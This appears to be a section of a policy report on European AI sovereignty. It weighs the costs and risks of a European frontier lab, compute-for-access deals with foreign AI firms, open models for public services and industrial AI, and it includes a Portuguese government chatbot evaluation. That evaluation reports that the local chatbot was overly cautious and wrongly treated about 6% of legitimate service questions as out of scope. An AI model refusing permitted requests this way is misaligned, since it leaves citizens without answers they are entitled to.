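InvestAI, an initiative the EU launched in February 2025, has a separate €200 billion target that often appears in the same discussions. Most of that money was supposed to come from private pledges. The €30 billion for gigafactories is only one part of InvestAI.

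The estimates of need are also weak evidence of demand, because they measure what it would cost to build the capacity the Commission wants. Much of the money would have to come from investors who expect paying customers. If those customers don't appear, a larger public budget would leave more chips unused.

The gigafactory contracts limit that risk by committing the EU to pay only for the first phase. If governments refuse the extra €4 billion, or European customers are scarce, the seven sites can stay at their opening size of about 220,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a third of the planned total.

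## Building a frontier model compared with the alternatives

Governments could instead put the €10 billion they plan to spend on gigafactories towards a European laboratory that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, a deal that guarantees access to foreign models, open models for public services, or AI for particular industries. These options differ greatly in cost, and each leaves Europe vulnerable in a different way.

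### A European frontier laboratory

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*. That is nearly twice the seven-year European Competitiveness Fund that the Commission has proposed, and the €10 billion would cover about two weeks of it. The paper's senior council includes the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager, though not every contributor endorses the whole paper.

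The Centre for Future Generations had asked for far less, €35 billion over three years, to fund a "CERN for AI", a joint institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The institute would mainly research how to make AI trustworthy, which may cost less than doing that research while also competing for customers.

Company spending gives a rough check on both figures. Stevens cites $135 billion for Meta, the most the company planned at the start of 2026 to invest that year. The €800 billion is equivalent to a little over twice that per year. Meta hasn't caught up with the leaders, though much of its spending supports advertising and social networks. Anthropic is at the frontier, and the revenue and profit it expected for the second quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $41 billion a year. The annual budget for CERN for AI is about a third of that, so it looks too small to keep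 a laboratory at the frontier. But Anthropic rents much of its computing power, which spreads the cost of the data centres over many years. A European laboratory that could also rent might need much less than €800 billion at first. Since frontier costs are growing fast, a total in the hundreds of billions is still plausible.

Private investors could pay some of the cost, but Euronews (2026) puts venture investment in AI at $7–8 billion a year in the EU, compared with $60–70 billion in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic can also pay for new models out of sales. Nič reports that their combined revenue is running at $100 billion a year and that European model developers earn less than 2% of that.

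Engineers and chips are scarce too. CFG counts fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per European vacancy for advanced AI engineers, so a large new laboratory would have to hire from abroad or from companies such as Mistral. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, notes that AI laboratories and the largest cloud companies have already reserved capacity for years ahead. A late European buyer would probably pay more and wait longer.

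Other countries could share the cost. The Centre for Future Generations proposes pooling resources with like-minded partners. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, suggests Britain, Norway, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India. More members would bring more money, but also more disputes about where to put the data centres and who may use the model first. A reader who claims to have co-written the CERN for AI proposal says in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they no longer support a publicly funded laboratory that competes directly at the frontier.

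The most likely failure is that the project loses political support halfway. Nič reports that the September group considers a half-hearted attempt probably the worst option. Europe could spend €100 billion and end up with a model that is too far behind to replace Claude and far more expensive than an open model of similar ability. If the project bought millions of American chips, the US government would also have years to stop it.

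Germany's SPRIND competition is meant to find new methods that avoid the usual cost of building a frontier model. Up to three winners should emerge in autumn 2028, each ready to raise €1 billion. That might be enough if one of the methods proves much cheaper, but it is far too little to reach the frontier with the usual methods.

### Guaranteed access to foreign models

Because of the cost of building a frontier model, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on securing access to other countries' models. The paper assumes that AI could transform the economy, science and geopolitics within a few years, faster than any earlier technology, and that people without the best models would be at a serious disadvantage. It accepts that this is disputed, and a reader who expects slower change has less reason to pay for guaranteed access.

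Under the group's proposed "compute for access" deal, a host country would offer an AI company land and fast permits for data centres. In return, the company would guarantee by contract that users in the host country get its models on the same terms as customers in its home country, including models it releases only to selected partners, such as Mythos. AI companies urgently need places where they can connect data centres to the grid quickly. Nič says France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula have cheap electricity, while Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with very large grid connections.

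The deal depends on Europe hosting enough computing for companies to care about losing it. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. Because the world total is growing fast, Europe would have to far more than triple its capacity to reach that share. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (The Future Society, 2026) puts 15% at over 50 gigawatts, about 25 times the capacity Europe expects to have at the end of 2026. If they ran constantly, data centres of that size would use roughly a sixth as much electricity as the whole EU does now.

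A large gigafactory would hold about €3 billion of computing equipment for every 150 megawatts. At that ratio, 50 gigawatts would need about €1 trillion of equipment, more than the frontier laboratory would cost. But foreign companies would pay for most of the equipment, while governments would pay for things like grid connections and any tax breaks.

ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* argues that hosting is also good business. A megawatt-hour of European electricity cost about $95 in 2025, but the computing it powers would rent for around $8,540 at Amazon's list prices. Most of that money would go to whoever owns the chips, so a country that only hosts the data centre would get a small share.

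#### Binding a foreign government

If a company broke the contract, it could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips, which the host could redirect to other users. This threat is fairly strong against a company that merely prefers to serve Americans first, but much weaker when the US government orders the company to withhold access. Anthropic couldn't have ignored the June 2026 order even if it had promised a German ministry access, and commercial contracts usually excuse a company whose government forbids it to deliver.

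A host country could write the contract so that the company loses its power supply if it cuts off service for any reason, including an order from Washington. The company would then have good reason to lobby against such an order, and US officials would know that American firms could lose their European data centres because of it. But taking the chips would invite retaliation, and they would be less useful without the owner's software. The Future Society also points out that companies, or the governments that license them, may refuse to put the weights of their best models in Europe if they doubt the security there. In that case, the host could seize the chips but not those models.

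An exemption agreed in advance might be worth more. The partial exemption for Mythos 5 in June took two weeks. European governments could ask now for a standing licence for named hospitals, grid operators and security agencies, so that they keep access when the next order comes. They could put the licence in an agreement between governments, but an American president who saw a security threat could still withdraw it, and no European court could prevent that.

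The guarantee therefore depends on what the United States would lose by breaking it. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends "strategic indispensability", meaning that the EU should build AI infrastructure others need instead of trying to own every layer. Stanciuc reports that the September group also wants willing member states to use Europe's existing strengths as leverage, above all ASML's lithography machines. The Centre for Future Generations doubts that such leverage would be very effective in practice, given the geopolitical sensitivities. Withholding new ASML machines would also take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could retaliate against the company directly.

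Hosting could deepen Europe's dependence. The Innovator describes a Future Society report warning that some foreign investments and access agreements look like gifts but gradually reduce Europe's ability to decide for itself. A region that relied on an American data centre for jobs and tax revenue might be the first to oppose enforcing the contract.

The European Commission is preparing a more modest plan for access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to The Record, the plan would set criteria for giving access to public bodies, critical infrastructure operators, security vendors and researchers, and prepare measures in case a foreign provider or government withdraws that access. The Commission would also explore buying access jointly. Desmarais reports that the Commission finds companies' current selection of early testers opaque. The plan is sensible and should cost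 little, but its criteria wouldn't bind Anthropic or the US government.

Lawfare, an American site on law and security, suggests a fallback it calls "AI latency", the ability to build a good-enough model quickly after losing access to the best ones. Computing power may not be the main constraint, because on the earlier estimates a large gigafactory at its opening size could repeat the computation used to train Mistral's Large 4 in about two weeks. But governments would need the right to interrupt other customers' work, and they would need engineers and training data ready to use. Paying a team to train models regularly is probably the only reliable way to keep the engineers and data ready.

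### Open models for public services

Many public bodies don't need a frontier model. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, tested this on the Portuguese government's chatbot, which a large technology company provides. Since January 2025, the chatbot has answered questions about more than 2,300 public services, such as registering a birth or renewing a passport.

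The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the government's website and built a rival chatbot that runs on their own computers. Both chatbots use retrieval, which means they first look up relevant pages and then give them to the language model together with the question. The rival searches by both wording and meaning, and uses the titles of up to ten matches to decide whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the model gets up to three full documents and writes an answer.

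The best version used Gervásio 70B, a Portuguese adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.3. The team stored each of the model's 70 billion weights in four bits, so they take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

The test had 146 short questions and a wordier version of each. In each set, 125 questions had answers on the website and 21 were outside the chatbot's scope, such as how to cook cod or claim a refund for a tarot reading. Llama 3.3 scored each of the chatbot's answers from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a correct one.

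| System | Short questions | Wordier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Qwen 32B alone | 3.31 | 3.10 |
| Mistral 24B alone | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local chatbot therefore did about as well as the commercial one. It also declined 60 of 61 inappropriate questions, such as requests for a medical diagnosis, while the commercial one declined all 61. Its main weakness was too much caution, as it classified about 6% of in-scope questions as out of scope.

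The lead of 0.12 on short questions is too small to mean much, especially because Llama graded a model adapted from itself. Retrieval raised Gervásio's score on short questions by 0.61, while the Portuguese adaptation raised Llama's by 0.24. The team didn't test plain Llama with retrieval, so it's unclear how much the adaptation still adds once the model has the right pages. If the adaptation adds little, a government could use almost any good open model and replace it when a better one appears.

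Branco and colleagues call the service affordable but don't give its cost in euros. They ran it on ten Nvidia L40 graphics cards. At an assumed €8,000 each, the cards would cost €80,000, probably less than a year's salary for two engineers to maintain the system. Speed is a bigger problem. With 100 people using the chatbot at once, the median time to generate 100 tokens, a short paragraph, was 23 seconds. With 500 people, it was a minute. The 8-billion-weight model took 1 second with 100 users, but its answers were much worse. More cards would shorten the wait, and so would a newer model that uses only part of its weights for each token.

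This is good evidence that a public body can run a well-defined service without renting a foreign model. It doesn't show that Europe can do without foreign models altogether, since the winning system was derived from Llama and ran on Nvidia chips. It is also easier for a chatbot to find and summarise official pages than for an agent to search a hospital's software for security flaws.

#### AI as public infrastructure

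Tarkowski and Sieker want to make such services possible across Europe by treating AI as public infrastructure. They call for a family of permanently open-source models under democratic control, along with shared data, software and computing power. Everyone should be able to use them, they should serve public goals, and public bodies should oversee, fund or run them. They also propose smaller models for science and particular sectors alongside the general ones.

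They define sovereignty as resilience, which they distinguish from making everything at home. Their main disagreement with the September group is that they treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects arrive gradually. A good public model that is a year behind will serve most purposes if AI changes the economy slowly, but the delay could matter a great deal if AI transforms research and security by 2030.

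The proposal is less clear about how good the models must be. Tarkowski and Sieker want them to stay at or near the frontier, but also write that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. The costs of those two aims could differ by several hundred billion euros.

Finding users would be easier if governments had to buy European AI, as Mistral's chief executive has proposed. Grimm objects in *Getting frontier access* that governments would get worse and more expensive systems. That is a real risk for security agencies, but the Portuguese result suggests it is small for routine information services. A rule that covers particular tasks and requires a test before purchase would be better than one that covers all government AI.

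### Whether followers can catch up cheaply

Tarkowski and Sieker argue that being first matters less than it used to. They cite DeepSeek and K2-Think, a model from Abu Dhabi, as evidence that distillation (training one model on a stronger model's answers) can produce capable systems with limited resources. Training costs support their argument. Repeating Large 4's training computation would take about 14 million H100-hours, or roughly €42 million at €3 an hour. Even if staff, failed runs and experiments made the total ten times higher, it would be about a two-thousandth of the €800 billion.

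But a follower depends on other developers' models. K2-Think's developers started from Alibaba's Qwen, and distillation needs a stronger model's answers. The supply of Chinese models is also uncertain. Three months before China drafted its export controls, its commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models with Alibaba and other developers, according to a Reuters report cited in Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*.

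The gap between open and closed models depends on the test and the date. CFG cites an Epoch AI finding that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Later evidence is less encouraging. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index more than doubled when the company revised its tests in October 2026. The reader who commented on Silicon Continent also thinks Chinese open models are falling further behind, and links to a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government has an interest in that conclusion, but its evaluation agrees with the revised index.

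Falling costs make it easier for followers to build models but harder to earn money from them. If the cost of producing a given ability falls tenfold a year, a follower could spend €500 million to match a model that cost €5 billion a year earlier. But competitors can do the same, so customers will pay less. Nič reports that the market pays a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European "fast follower". This matters to investors, who need a return, but not to a city council that only wants a chatbot.

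AI could also widen the lead by speeding up AI research. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve by one unit a month, and the follower is six months behind. The leader then develops a model that doubles its rate of improvement, and keeps the model private. After a year the leader has gained 24 units and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from 6 units to 18. Measured in time, the follower's lag has grown only from six months to nine. Reports that give the lag in months could understate how much the gap in capability has widened.

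If the leader sells the research model, the follower can speed up too, so a European laboratory behind the frontier would have its own reasons to want guaranteed access to American models. Nobody knows how large the effect will be, but it weakens any plan that relies on catching up later. Waiting is less risky for services like the Portuguese chatbot, because a model that can already answer questions about passports won't get worse at it when a better one appears.

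### Specialising in industry, health and robotics

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, wants Europe to compete in applying AI to its industries. Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, presented a blueprint to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) reports that the blueprint isn't binding and aims to cut the time from research to practical use from years to months. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) describes the aim as leading in the industries where AI has the most potential. These include health care and manufacturing, where Europe already has strong companies, and robotics.

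European companies have an advantage in data that nobody can collect from the web. A machine-tool maker may have decades of records on what breaks and why, and a hospital network has scans with known diagnoses. A specialised model trained on such data can be small enough to run inside a factory.

Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* calls it naive to think that a specialised application can compete with systems that use ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The Polish cultural test partly supports this, since a large general model easily beat a local one. But most of the answers to the test's questions were on the web, unlike a factory's fault records. A specialised company could build on the best general model and add its own data, though it would then depend on that model's owner.

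The blueprint also calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). The September strategy has the same target, but it fits the blueprint less well, because hospitals and factories need computing power to run models but almost certainly not 50 gigawatts within four years. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (Martens, 2024) had already warned that the EU's focus on hardware overlooked the other things an AI business needs, such as enough large customers. Most of the capacity would have to serve foreign companies, so the industrial plan would also need something like the compute-for-access deal.

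New gigafactories may also open too late to help Europe catch up. The estimate in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) comes from Snabe, the envoy. That period ends in May 2028 at the latest, and the first large gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of that year. If Snabe is right, better use of existing models and data centres will matter more than new buildings.

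### Which kind of sovereignty each option buys

| Option | Cost to taxpayers | What it secures | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Perhaps hundreds of billions of euros | Building the successor, at the frontier | It stays behind, or chip deliveries stop |
| Guaranteed access | Grid connections, tax breaks and political concessions | Continued use of the best models | A foreign government overrides the contract |
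| Open models for public services | About €80,000 of chips for a chatbot, perhaps €400 million for a model like Large 4 | Continued use, the ability to change the model, and freedom from foreign orders | The models become outdated, or too few people use them |
| Industrial specialisation | Flexible, from single grants to large programmes | Income and some bargaining power | General models overtake the specialised ones, or their suppliers withdraw |

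Industrial specialisation does not by itself give Europe any of the four abilities. A world-leading German robot maker could still lose access to its language model overnight. Specialisation mainly serves the Commission's broader aim of industrial strength, and it could make foreign governments more reluctant to start a dispute.

Guaranteed access and open models fail in different circumstances, so each is more useful alongside the other. A US government order could end access to Claude without affecting an open model on a server in Lisbon. As long as access lasts, the open model only has to handle the work that can't stop, and the government can use Claude for the rest. Using both would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, but each ministry would have to decide in advance which work belongs on which model and practise switching between them.
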